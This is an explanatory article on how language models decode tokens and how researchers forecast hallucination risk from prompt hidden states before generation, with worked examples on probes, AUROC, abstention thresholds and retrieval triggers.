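# Predicting hallucination before generation and modifying token sampling to avoid it

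## How a language model writes an answer and what counts as a hallucination

In research on language models, a hallucination is fluent output that is false about the world or that has no support in the material the user supplied. It usually arrives in the same even tone as a correct answer, so a reader often has no way to tell the two apart. Developers can work on the problem by retraining a model, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes. Two other remedies leave the weights as they are. One is to estimate, before the model has written anything, how likely its answer is to be false. The other is to change how the model's predictions turn into text, so that an unsupported word is less likely to come out. Both depend on how a model produces an answer in the first place, and one easy question will do as an example: "In which city was Barack Obama born?"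 (Honolulu.)

### From the question to the first token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a model that assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. To write an answer, the model computes these probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats.

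The model processes the whole prompt in a single step called prefill. *FlowPrefill* (2026), a paper on scheduling requests to language models, describes this step as a parallel pass over all the prompt's tokens that also predicts the first token of the answer.

During that pass, the model turns each token of the question into a vector, a list of numbers, which a series of layers then revises in turn. Models usually have 12 to 96 layers or more, according to Jurafsky and Martin. Each layer uses a mechanism called attention to add information from earlier tokens to a token's vector. The vector for "born", for example, can come to include the information that the question is about Obama. A hidden state is the vector that a particular layer computes for a particular token. Qwen3-1.7B, the small open model that Kazei (2026) mainly studies in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language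 Models*, has 28 layers, and each hidden state consists of 2,048 numbers.

In these models, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The vector for "city" therefore contains nothing about Obama, whose name comes later in the question. Only the hidden state of the prompt's last token can draw on the entire question, and the model starts its answer from that token. It multiplies the token's final-layer vector by a large matrix to get a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Qwen3-1.7B has about 152,000 of these scores.

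A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With $u_i$ for the logit of token $i$ and $T$ for a setting called temperature, the probability of token $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1. These results form the next-token distribution. The software around the model picks one token from it, appends that token to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop stops when the software picks a special end token or the answer reaches a length limit. Each new token requires running all the layers again, but the software stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens and does not recompute them.

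### Picking a token

The procedure for turning these distributions into text is called decoding. Suppose the prompt asks only for the name of the city, each city name is a single token, and there are only four candidates. Let their logits be 2 for Honolulu, 1 for Chicago, 0 for Jakarta and −1 for Boston (numbers invented for easy arithmetic).

At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37. They sum to 11.48, so Honolulu's probability is 7.39 / 11.48, or 64.4%. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every logit before the exponential, which widens the gaps between the candidates and raises Honolulu's probability to 86.5%. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of sampling.

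Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, draws only from the most probable candidates. The software adds up the candidates' probabilities, starting with the most probable, until the total reaches a threshold $p$. It then discards the remaining candidates, rescales the probabilities of those it kept so that they sum to 1, and draws from them. With $p$ at 0.9 and a temperature of 1, Honolulu and Chicago total 88.1%, so the software also keeps Jakarta, which brings the total to 96.8%, and discards Boston. At a temperature of 0.5, Honolulu and Chicago already total 98.2%, so it discards Jakarta too.

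| Candidate | Logit | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honolulu | 2 | 64.4% | 86.5% | 66.5% | 100% |
| Chicago | 1 | 23.7% | 11.7% | 24.5% | 0% |
| Jakarta | 0 | 8.7% | 1.6% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Boston | −1 | 3.2% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |

With the same model and the same logits, about 36% of answers name a wrong city under one decoding setting, and none do under greedy decoding. Changing the decoding method can therefore reduce hallucination, but greedy decoding succeeds here only because the top candidate is the right one. If the logits of Honolulu and Chicago were swapped, it would answer "Chicago" every time. Top-p removes Boston and rescales the remaining probabilities, which makes Chicago slightly more likely than before.

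Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* to make long passages readable, not to test whether they were true. They worked mainly with GPT-2 Large, a now outdated model with 762 million weights. The model got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university when they searched for the most probable continuation, and it produced gibberish when they sampled from the full distribution. They blamed the gibberish on the "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable by itself. Together, such tokens can be drawn often. If 150,000 tokens each have a probability of one in a million, one of them will come up in 15% of draws.

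According to Jurafsky and Martin, developers of large models generally avoid greedy decoding for the same reasons and use sampling instead. Researchers often use greedy decoding in experiments because it gives the same answer on every run. Kazei used it throughout. A hallucination rate measured this way may differ from the rate users see when the same model uses sampling.

One more quantity comes from the next-token distribution. Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is:

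$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and with four candidates it can be at most 2 bits. In the example, it is 1.37 bits at a temperature of 1 and 0.66 bits at 0.5. High entropy can be a sign that the model has no firm answer, but it can also mean that several good answers begin with different tokens, such as "Honolulu", "He" and "Barack".

### False about the world, or unfaithful to a source

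Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define a hallucination as content that is fluent and grammatical but factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. This definition covers two different failures, which Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses the same two categories.

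Factuality is agreement with the world. One of Kazei's test questions asks who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer is Rod Steiger, but Qwen3-1.7B confidently names someone else. Faithfulness is agreement with a source the model has been given, such as a document. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the prompt asks for a summary of a paragraph that places the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary puts it in "the mountain ranges of central Africa". A reader can catch that mistake by comparing the summary with the paragraph, without knowing any geography.

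An output can be true without being supported by the reference text. In an example from Alansari and Luqman, an answer about the author of *Pride and Prejudice* adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. This may well be true, but the reference text does not contain it. Such an addition is harmless, perhaps welcome, when a chatbot answers a reader's question, but in a summary of a medical record an unsupported detail would be a fault even if it were correct.

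The meaning of "hallucination" has shifted over the years, so older results need careful reading. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination, so a true statement could still count as a hallucination if it was missing from the source. Jurafsky and Martin now use the word for factually incorrect text, especially invented people and facts. Huang and colleagues also count ignored instructions and contradictory reasoning steps as failures of faithfulness. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the overlapping schemes as a sign that the field has not yet settled its categories. Kazei uses "confabulation" instead, because "hallucination" suggests a false perception, which a language model does not have.

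Declining to answer, or abstention, is a separate outcome. Kazei put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 235 correctly, declined 147 and got 402 wrong. Counting refusals as errors would make an unhelpful model look the same as a misleading one. The model declined only questions about things later than its training data. It answered all 153 obscure questions about earlier facts, such as the one about the 1968 award, and got about two-thirds of them wrong.

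### Probes and AUROC

Token probabilities only weakly predict such errors. In Kazei's experiment, the average token in a correct answer had a probability of about 0.90, compared with 0.86 in the other answers, and the two groups overlapped heavily. Researchers have therefore turned to the model's hidden states, which contain much more information than these probabilities.

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property from hidden states. To build one, researchers run the model on many questions, save the hidden state at the last prompt token for each, and label each question by whether the model went on to answer correctly. A linear probe then learns one coefficient for each number in the hidden state. It multiplies each number by its coefficient, adds the results, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training the probe doesn't change the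 language model. If the probe succeeds on new questions, the hidden state contains information related to the label, but the model may not use that information, as Kazei points out.

Researchers commonly grade such detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector gives a random false answer a higher risk score than a random correct one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Accuracy can be high even when a detector is useless. Of the 549 questions that Qwen3-1.7B either declined or got wrong, 402 were wrong, so a detector that labels everything "wrong" would be right 73% of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5.

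An AUROC is easier to interpret alongside that of a simple baseline. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports results on 444 programming tasks for a linear probe trained to predict whether a model's first attempt would pass the tests. The probe used only the hidden state at the last prompt token, a vector of 2,560 numbers, and reached an AUROC of 0.881 on tasks it had not seen. Prompt length alone reached 0.657, presumably because harder tasks take longer to describe, so part of what the probe detects may be information that prompt length also provides. AUROC also measures only ranking, so a detector can rank every answer perfectly even if the probabilities it assigns are far off.

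### Before the answer, during it and after it

The system can first act after the model has processed the prompt and before it produces a token. By then, the model has computed hidden states for the whole question, and a probe can use one of them to estimate the hallucination risk, which the next section defines exactly. If the estimate is high, the system can abstain, look up a document before answering, or pass the question to a stronger model.

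A forecast at this point can work only if the hidden state already carries some information about a fact that is several tokens away. In the reply "Barack Obama was born in Honolulu", for example, the city is the sixth word, while the first set of logits concerns how to begin the sentence. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested such forecasts on models from three open families, with 7 to 70 billion weights. Their linear probes, which had access only to the question, were better than the models' own stated confidence at predicting whether the coming answer would be correct.

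The other opportunity to intervene comes at every token, after the model computes the logits and before the software appends a token. The software can lower some scores, remove candidates, or change the temperature. It can do this only at the sixth word, where the choice is between Honolulu and Chicago, and leave sampling unchanged for the rest of the sentence.

Most detectors work later than either of these, on a finished answer. *HaluNet* (2025), for instance, scores a completed answer using the token probabilities, entropy and hidden states recorded during generation. Other methods compare the text with sources, or have the model answer several times and look for disagreement. A late check has more information to use, since there is a definite claim to look up. Its drawback, in the words of *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), is that "hallucinated content has already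 been produced". The system then has to withdraw or rewrite that content, and the user may have already read it if the answer was displayed as it was generated.

Acting early avoids that and can also save computing time. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) points out that a system with a forecast can abstain, search or switch models without first generating a full answer. An early mistake can also lead to others, because each token becomes context for the ones after it. If the user had asked for the hospital too, a model that had just written "Chicago" might well name a hospital in Chicago.

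## The risk of a false answer, defined before anything is written

Once a model has written "Chicago", a checker can mark the answer wrong. Before the model writes anything, each answer it might give has a probability, and a forecast made at that point estimates the total probability of the wrong answers.

### What the forecast estimates

Miftakhova and Zaytsev, in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, write this quantity as $p^*(x)$, where $x$ is the prompt:

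$$p^*(x) = \sum_a p(a \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[a \text{ is wrong}]$$

Here $p(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers $x$ with $a$, and the last factor is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In the Honolulu example, the three wrong cities have a total probability of 35.6% at a temperature of 1, so the risk is 0.356. For longer answers, $p(a \mid x)$ is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The sum then has too many terms to compute, so researchers estimate it from sampled answers.

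As the Honolulu example showed, the risk depends on the decoding method. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.40 and six wrong answers have 0.10 each. Greedy decoding gives the right answer every time, but sampling at a temperature of 1 gives a wrong one 60% of the time. Sampling has the lower risk if a wrong answer has 0.40 and six wordings of the right answer have 0.10 each, because greedy decoding is then always wrong, while sampling is wrong 40% of the time. The table gives the risk in both cases under several settings, treating each answer as a single token.

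| Decoding | Right answer 0.40, six wrong answers 0.10 each | Wrong answer 0.40, six right wordings 0.10 each |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 75% | 25% |
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 27% | 73% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.5 | 20% | 80% |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature reduces the risk in one case and raises it in the other, so a risk figure means little without the decoding settings. Under greedy decoding, the model gives the same answer on every run, so the risk for any single prompt is either 0 or 1. A forecast of 0.3 can then only mean that about three in ten similar prompts lead to a wrong answer.

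The idea goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). They used models of up to 52 billion weights, which are now long outdated. They defined P(IK), for "I know", as the probability that a model will answer a question correctly when it samples at a temperature of 1, so P(IK) equals $1 - p^*(x)$ at that temperature. To train a predictor of P(IK), they drew 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, they put 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" in the training set. They built the predictor by adding an extra output to the model and retraining the whole model, whereas the probes in the previous section are separate from the model.

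Kadavath and colleagues also studied P(True), the probability that a particular proposed answer is correct. Unlike P(IK), it can't be computed without a proposed answer. Miftakhova and Zaytsev describe the 2022 method as conditioning on a proposed answer, which is accurate for P(True) but not for P(IK).

The risk of a false answer depends on the model as well as the question. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models that had the same design and 12 billion weights each but were trained on different text. In one set of trivia questions, the first model correctly answered 650 that the second got wrong, and the second correctly answered 826 that the first got wrong.

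### Estimating the risk from samples

To train a forecaster, researchers need a label for each prompt. Many have used a single greedy answer, with a label of 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. In the first case above, that label is 0 although the risk under sampling is 0.60, and running greedy decoding again gives the same 0. Miftakhova and Zaytsev instead draw $N$ answers at a temperature of 1 and use the share that are wrong, which they call a soft target:

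$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} Z_j$$

$Z_j$ is 1 if the $j$-th answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Each prompt has ten answers, so seven wrong ones give it a label of 0.7.

This label is an unbiased estimate of $p^*$, because each $Z_j$ equals 1 with probability $p^*$ and the average of $N$ of them therefore has expected value $p^*$. Any one label may still be too high or too low. The typical error is the square root of $p^*(1-p^*)/N$. For a true risk of 0.6, that is 0.49 with one sample, 0.15 with ten and 0.09 with thirty.

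It also has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate that uses only these right-or-wrong results. Because the samples are independent, a sequence with $k$ wrong answers has probability $(p^*)^k(1-p^*)^{N-k}$ whatever their order, so only the count $k$ carries information about the risk. Averaging an unbiased estimate over all orders with the same $k$ keeps its expected value and cannot raise its variance. For example, an estimate that uses only the first answer (1 if wrong, 0 if right) averages to $k/N$, the chance that the first answer is one of the $k$ wrong ones. Every other unbiased estimate also averages to $k/N$, because no other function of the count has the expected value $p^*$ for every possible $p^*$, so none can have a lower variance.

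Miftakhova and Zaytsev also tried giving more weight to likely answers in the label, and their forecasts became slightly worse. Sampling already produces likely answers more often, so weighting them counts their probability twice.

A noisy label can still teach a probe the right value. The training loss for a forecast $q$ is

$$\ell = -\hat{y}\log q - (1-\hat{y})\log(1-q)$$

This is a linear function of $\hat{y}$, so its expected value is the same as if the label were exactly $p^*$, and the forecast that minimizes it is $q = p^*$. With $m$ training prompts, their bound on the error due to sampling noise shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{mN}$. Drawing more answers per prompt doesn't solve the separate problem of having too few prompts to learn from.

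The derivation makes three assumptions, and each can fail in practice.

The definition of risk requires every answer to be either right or wrong, which suits a question about a birthplace better than a request for a biography. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) suggest treating a long response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, though they add that degrees of hallucination would be more natural. Under this rule, a biography with 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, has a 64% risk of counting as an error.

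The temperature also has to stay fixed. Labels from samples at a temperature of 1 estimate the risk at that temperature. In the first case above, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the risk from 60% to 27%. Miftakhova and Zaytsev did not test how accurate their forecasts are when the deployed model uses a different temperature.

Finally, the grader has to be reliable. Theirs is a program that accepts any response containing the reference answer, so it would wrongly accept "Chicago, not Honolulu". Graders can also reject right answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that a valid answer may be missing from the reference list. Suppose a grader rejects 10% of right answers and makes no other errors. A prompt with a true risk of 0.20 then gets an average label of 0.28, however many answers the researchers draw. Reliability can vary considerably between graders.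 Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared graders with carefully reviewed labels that marked 240 replies as right, wrong or an abstention. A language model agreed with the labels on 97.1% of the replies, and a text-matching program on 83.8%.

### Why entropy is a different quantity

Sampling also shows how much a model's answers vary, which can be measured without reference answers. One measure is the entropy of the distribution over whole answers, which uses the same formula as the entropy of the next token. This measure treats "Honolulu" and "the city of Honolulu" as different answers. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it groups the sampled answers by meaning and is computed over the groups. Miftakhova and Zaytsev attribute the method to Farquhar and colleagues (2024).

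Different answers to the same question are often a useful warning that a model may be wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. But a model can also give the same wrong answer every time, in which case the entropy of its answers is zero and the risk of a false answer is 1.

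But some questions have many right answers. Kadavath and colleagues give an example they credit to Owain Evans, which is to ask for a composite number (a product of smaller whole numbers) between 1 and 100. There are 74 such numbers, so a model that picks one at random has very high entropy even though it never makes a mistake.

| Model's answers | Answer entropy (bits) | Semantic entropy (bits) | Risk |
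|---|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer every time | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Right answer 0.40, six different wrong answers 0.10 each | 2.52 | 2.52 | 60% |
| Wrong answer 0.40, six wordings of one right answer 0.10 each | 2.52 | 0.97 | 40% |
| Any of 74 right answers, equally likely | 6.21 | 6.21 | 0% |

Evans's example was also meant as a warning about P(IK). A model that doesn't know what a composite number is could pick a number from 1 to 100 at random and be right about three-quarters of the time. A low risk means that the answer will probably be right, but the model may still not know the subject.

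### When to answer and when to abstain

Whether a given risk is acceptable depends on the harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ points and an abstention earns 0. If the risk is $r$, answering earns $(1-r) - cr$ points on average. That is more than 0 when

$$1 - r > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The system should therefore answer only if its chance of being right exceeds $c/(1+c)$. This threshold is 50% if the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a right answer, and 90% if the penalty is nine times the reward. Moon traces this kind of rule to Chow's 1970 work.

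Kalai and colleagues start from the threshold and work back to the penalty. They propose that test questions state a confidence target $t$ and that mistakes cost $t/(1-t)$ points, which is the same rule with $t = c/(1+c)$. Targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 then correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle one, but its own formula gives 3.)

Most tests have no such penalty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". When $c$ is 0, the threshold is also 0, so a model should always guess. They argue that this kind of grading is a major reason hallucinations persist after training, since developers select models that score well on such tests.

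The simplest way to apply a threshold would be to state it in the prompt and have the model answer or abstain accordingly. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were leading models in late 2025. All four abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, each would still have scored higher by never answering.

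Smaller open models did worse. Moon tested 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion weights and found that their abstention rate depended heavily on the prompt's wording and hardly at all on the threshold. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate at a threshold of 0.75 from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

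Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon had each model answer every question, asked it for P(True), and adjusted these scores to match how often such answers were right. The software then kept only the answers whose score exceeded the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5 it kept 46% of the answers, of which 71% were right, and raising the threshold to 0.9 left 4% of the answers, of which 89% were right.

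This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 0.75 are right about 75% of the time. When Moon adjusted the scores using one trivia dataset, TriviaQA, and applied them to another, PopQA, the system did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than if it had never answered. Forecasts made before generation also need calibration, and on a new dataset they can fail even to rank questions by risk. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) tested hallucination probes on unfamiliar datasets, and most did little better than chance.

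### The cost of false alarms

Even a fairly good detector makes a system withhold many correct answers. Suppose a model would get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a detector flags 80% of these along with 20% of the questions the model would get right. If the system abstains on every flagged question, it withholds 160 wrong answers and 160 correct ones.

| | Would be right | Would be wrong | Total |
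|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, system abstains | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Not flagged, system answers | 640 | 40 | 680 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The detector cuts the error rate among the answers given from 20% to 5.9% (40 of 680). It also blocks 160 correct answers, so half of all abstentions are unnecessary. If $c$ is the penalty for a wrong answer, the score is $800 - 200c$ without the detector and $640 - 40c$ with it, so the detector raises the score only if $c$ is above 1. At a penalty of 3, the score rises from 200 to 520. With no penalty, it falls from 800 to 640.

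As the model improves, the detector withholds more correct answers for each error it prevents. If the same model got only 50 of the 1,000 questions wrong, the same detector would prevent 40 errors and withhold 190 correct answers. It would then be worth using only if a wrong answer did more than 4.75 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

In 2026, Kalai and colleagues measured a trade of this kind by having each model answer a question twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, their scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% of all questions to 9%, while right answers fell from 71% to 61%. That trade is worthwhile if mistakes do serious harm, but on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, the system that abstains scores ten points lower. The method also requires two full answers and a comparison for every question.

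### Looking the answer up or asking a stronger model

Abstaining is the cheapest response to a high risk, but it leaves the user without an answer. Adding a retrieved document to the prompt or using a stronger model may provide one, but both cost something, and neither is certain to help. If $r$ is the risk of answering directly, $r'$ the risk after retrieval, and $k$ the cost of retrieval in points, then retrieval beats a direct answer when

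$$(1+c)(r - r') > k$$

Retrieval must also score higher than abstaining. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a false answer loses 3, abstaining earns 0, and retrieval deducts 0.1. If the risk of a false answer without retrieval is $r = 0.5$, answering directly earns −1 on average. If retrieval reduces the risk to $r' = 0.1$, it earns 0.5 on average and is the best choice. If it reduces the risk only to $r' = 0.3$, it earns −0.3, and the system should abstain. A forecast from the original prompt estimates $r$ but not $r'$.

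Retrieval can make answers worse. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that retrieval supplies missing evidence but adds uncertainty when the evidence is irrelevant or contradictory. In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) measured both effects on 500 questions from each of six datasets, using Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, and a search engine over Wikipedia. One of their triggers retrieves a document if the entropy is too high at the most uncertain token of a draft answer written by the model.

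| Dataset | Correct, never retrieving | Correct, always retrieving | Correct, with trigger | Retrievals per 100 questions, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 65.0% | 22 |
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 50.6% | 73 |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 100 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.4% | 99 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 37.6% | 95 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 100 |

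On TriviaQA, where the model already knew most of the answers, always retrieving made it less accurate, and the trigger gave the best result with far fewer searches. But the trigger got only seven more questions right out of 500 than never retrieving did. On four of the other datasets, the trigger retrieved for nearly every question, so it saved almost no searches, and it added work because the model wrote a draft and then a second answer. On SQuAD, this meant two model runs per question instead of one, with no gain in accuracy. A forecast from the prompt would make the draft unnecessary, but these results don't show whether it would choose the right questions.

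Other triggers also rely on drafts. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) computes the uncertainty of a complete draft. As the permitted uncertainty rises, more questions skip retrieval and the answers to those questions become less accurate. *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) uses less computation by stopping the draft after a few tokens. For models that write out long chains of reasoning, *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) decides repeatedly along the way whether to retrieve. Replacing its trigger with random retrieval lowered its score for overlap with the reference answers by 8.5%, so the benefit depends on choosing the right moment.

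Two questions could have the same $p^*$ and still need different remedies, depending on the reason for the risk. Dey, Ounis and McDonald (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering*, compare two questions about football coaches. A model may never have learned who coaches Forest Green Rovers, a small English club, and needs to look it up. For Chelsea, its training text names several past coaches, and more reasoning about dates may be enough to pick the current one. Dey and colleagues propose separate probes for missing and conflicting knowledge but have not yet tested them. In a preliminary experiment with Llama-2-7b-chat, a much older model, they used semantic entropy to trigger retrieval. This beat never retrieving by 5.9% and always retrieving by 3.3%.

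A system can also repeat the forecast after retrieval to estimate $r'$. When Kadavath and colleagues asked their largest model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, its P(IK) was 18%. P(IK) rose to 78% when they put an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. If the estimated risk is still high after retrieval, the system can abstain or try a stronger model.

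For some questions, a stronger model is the better choice from the start. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. They note that search may not help with such miscalculations. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

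## Estimating the risk from the model's internal state

A forecasting probe estimates a question's hallucination risk from the hidden states that the model computes during prefill, before it writes an answer. Researchers train the probe on questions whose answers they can grade, but using it on a new question requires no grading. Sampling ten answers also gives a fair estimate of the risk, but the model has to write all ten and someone has to grade them.

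### Building the probe

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues followed a typical procedure with six open models and 60,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset:

1. Run the model on each question and save the hidden state of the last token at every second layer (every fourth in models with more than 10 billion weights).
2. Let the model answer at a temperature of 0.
3. Compare the answer with the reference answer and label the question "right" or "wrong".
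4. Set aside 10,000 questions, fit a probe at each saved layer, and keep the layer with the highest AUROC.
5. Divide the remaining questions into five parts, fit the probe on four and test it on the fifth. Repeat until each part has served once as the test.

Running the models took about 160 GPU hours, while fitting a probe took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor. Fitting on 160 questions gave a reasonably good probe, and 2,560 questions worked as well as 48,540.

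The usual linear probe computes the risk as

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the saved hidden state, $w$ holds one coefficient for each number in $h$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimize the loss from the previous section.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used something simpler still. They averaged the hidden states of the questions that the model got right, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction:

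$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad s(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

The score $s(h)$ measures how far a new hidden state lies along that direction from the midpoint $\mu$ of the two averages. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, averaging (4, 3) for right answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. Then $w$ is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A new question at (3.5, 2) is 1 above the midpoint in both numbers, so its score is (3 + 4)/5 = 1.4, which puts it on the side of the right answers. The score ranks questions but is not a probability, so it needs calibration before a system can compare it with a threshold.

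Mistakes in grading or splitting the data can make a probe look better than it is. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and such replies had some of the lowest scores. Part of their AUROC therefore comes from predicting abstentions, which are not hallucinations. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) describes two more problems. On a set of school math problems, 60.6% of answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens, but with 448 tokens the model was right in 94.2% of the answers that the grader could parse. Many of the original "errors" were answers cut off by the token limit. In earlier work, Kirin had also built several examples from each question and split them at random, so examples from the same question ended up in both the training and test sets, which inflated the results. Keeping all examples from a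 question in the same set prevents this.

### Weighting the prompt's tokens

A probe on the last token works only if the model has already gathered the relevant information there. Attention probing draws on every token of the prompt and learns how much weight to give each one. Other researchers developed it for finished answers, and Miftakhova and Zaytsev adapted it to prompts in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*. With $h_j$ for the hidden state of token $j$ at a chosen layer, and $q$ for a vector that the probe learns, the forecast is

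$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{q^\top h_j}}{\sum_k e^{q^\top h_k}}, \qquad \bar{h} = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j, \qquad \hat{p} = \sigma(w^\top \bar{h} + b)$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ are a softmax of the scores $q^\top h_j$, the same function that turns logits into probabilities. For example, "In which city was Barack Obama born?" has eight tokens if each word and the question mark count as one. If $q^\top h_j$ is 2 for "Obama" and 0 for the rest, "Obama" gets 51% of the weight and each other token gets 7%. A plain average would give each token 12.5%.

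On the SQuAD dataset, attention probing raised the AUROC by 0.08 to 0.18 over a linear probe trained on the same right-or-wrong labels. But that linear probe was a weak baseline because it averaged all the prompt's tokens at the final layer, while most linear probes use the last token at an earlier layer. In the preprint *HALT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (January 2026) compared several ways of combining tokens on Qwen2.5-7B and found that the AUROCs differed by only about 0.03.

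Mrykhin and Malykh change the model's input instead. Their Prompt Embedding Probes insert a few extra vectors among those of the prompt's tokens. They train these vectors together with a linear probe and keep the model's weights fixed. With $M$ extra vectors of $d$ numbers each, the method trains $Md + d + 1$ numbers. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion weights on trivia, math and medical questions. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, this forecast beat an ordinary linear probe that had access to the finished answer and scored between 0.51 and 0.82.

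The method takes more compute to train because every update requires running the language model again. For the largest model, training on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, took about 27 hours on one high-end GPU. The inserted vectors also alter the hidden states of the tokens after them, so the system has to process the prompt a second time to get the model's usual answer.

### Early results from 2024

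*LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested hallucination forecasting on 15 kinds of task, including translation, summarization and dialogue, with more than 700 datasets. The main model was Llama 2 7B, which is now long outdated. A small neural network applied to the last token's hidden state predicted whether the response would be a hallucination with 84.3% accuracy on average. Its accuracy was 74.2% on dialogue, 76.9% on translation and 96% on converting numbers. When asked directly whether it could answer accurately, the model said yes almost every time.

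The 84.3% accuracy figure is probably higher than a user would see, because Ji and colleagues labelled responses with three automatic measures and kept only those on which all three agreed, which removed the borderline cases. Accuracy also depended on the task. A probe trained on question answering was 65.1% accurate on translation, and one trained on translation was 37.5% accurate on question answering, which is worse than chance.

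*Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) used even less of the prompt. Its probe, KEEN, predicts, from only the name of a person or thing, the share of questions about it that a model will answer correctly. Pythia 12B, for example, answered 67% of 12 questions about George Washington correctly. Gottesman and Geva put the name after the phrase "This document describes" and averaged the hidden states of the name's last token from three layers about three-quarters of the way through the model. They then trained KEEN, a linear probe with a sigmoid, on these averages.

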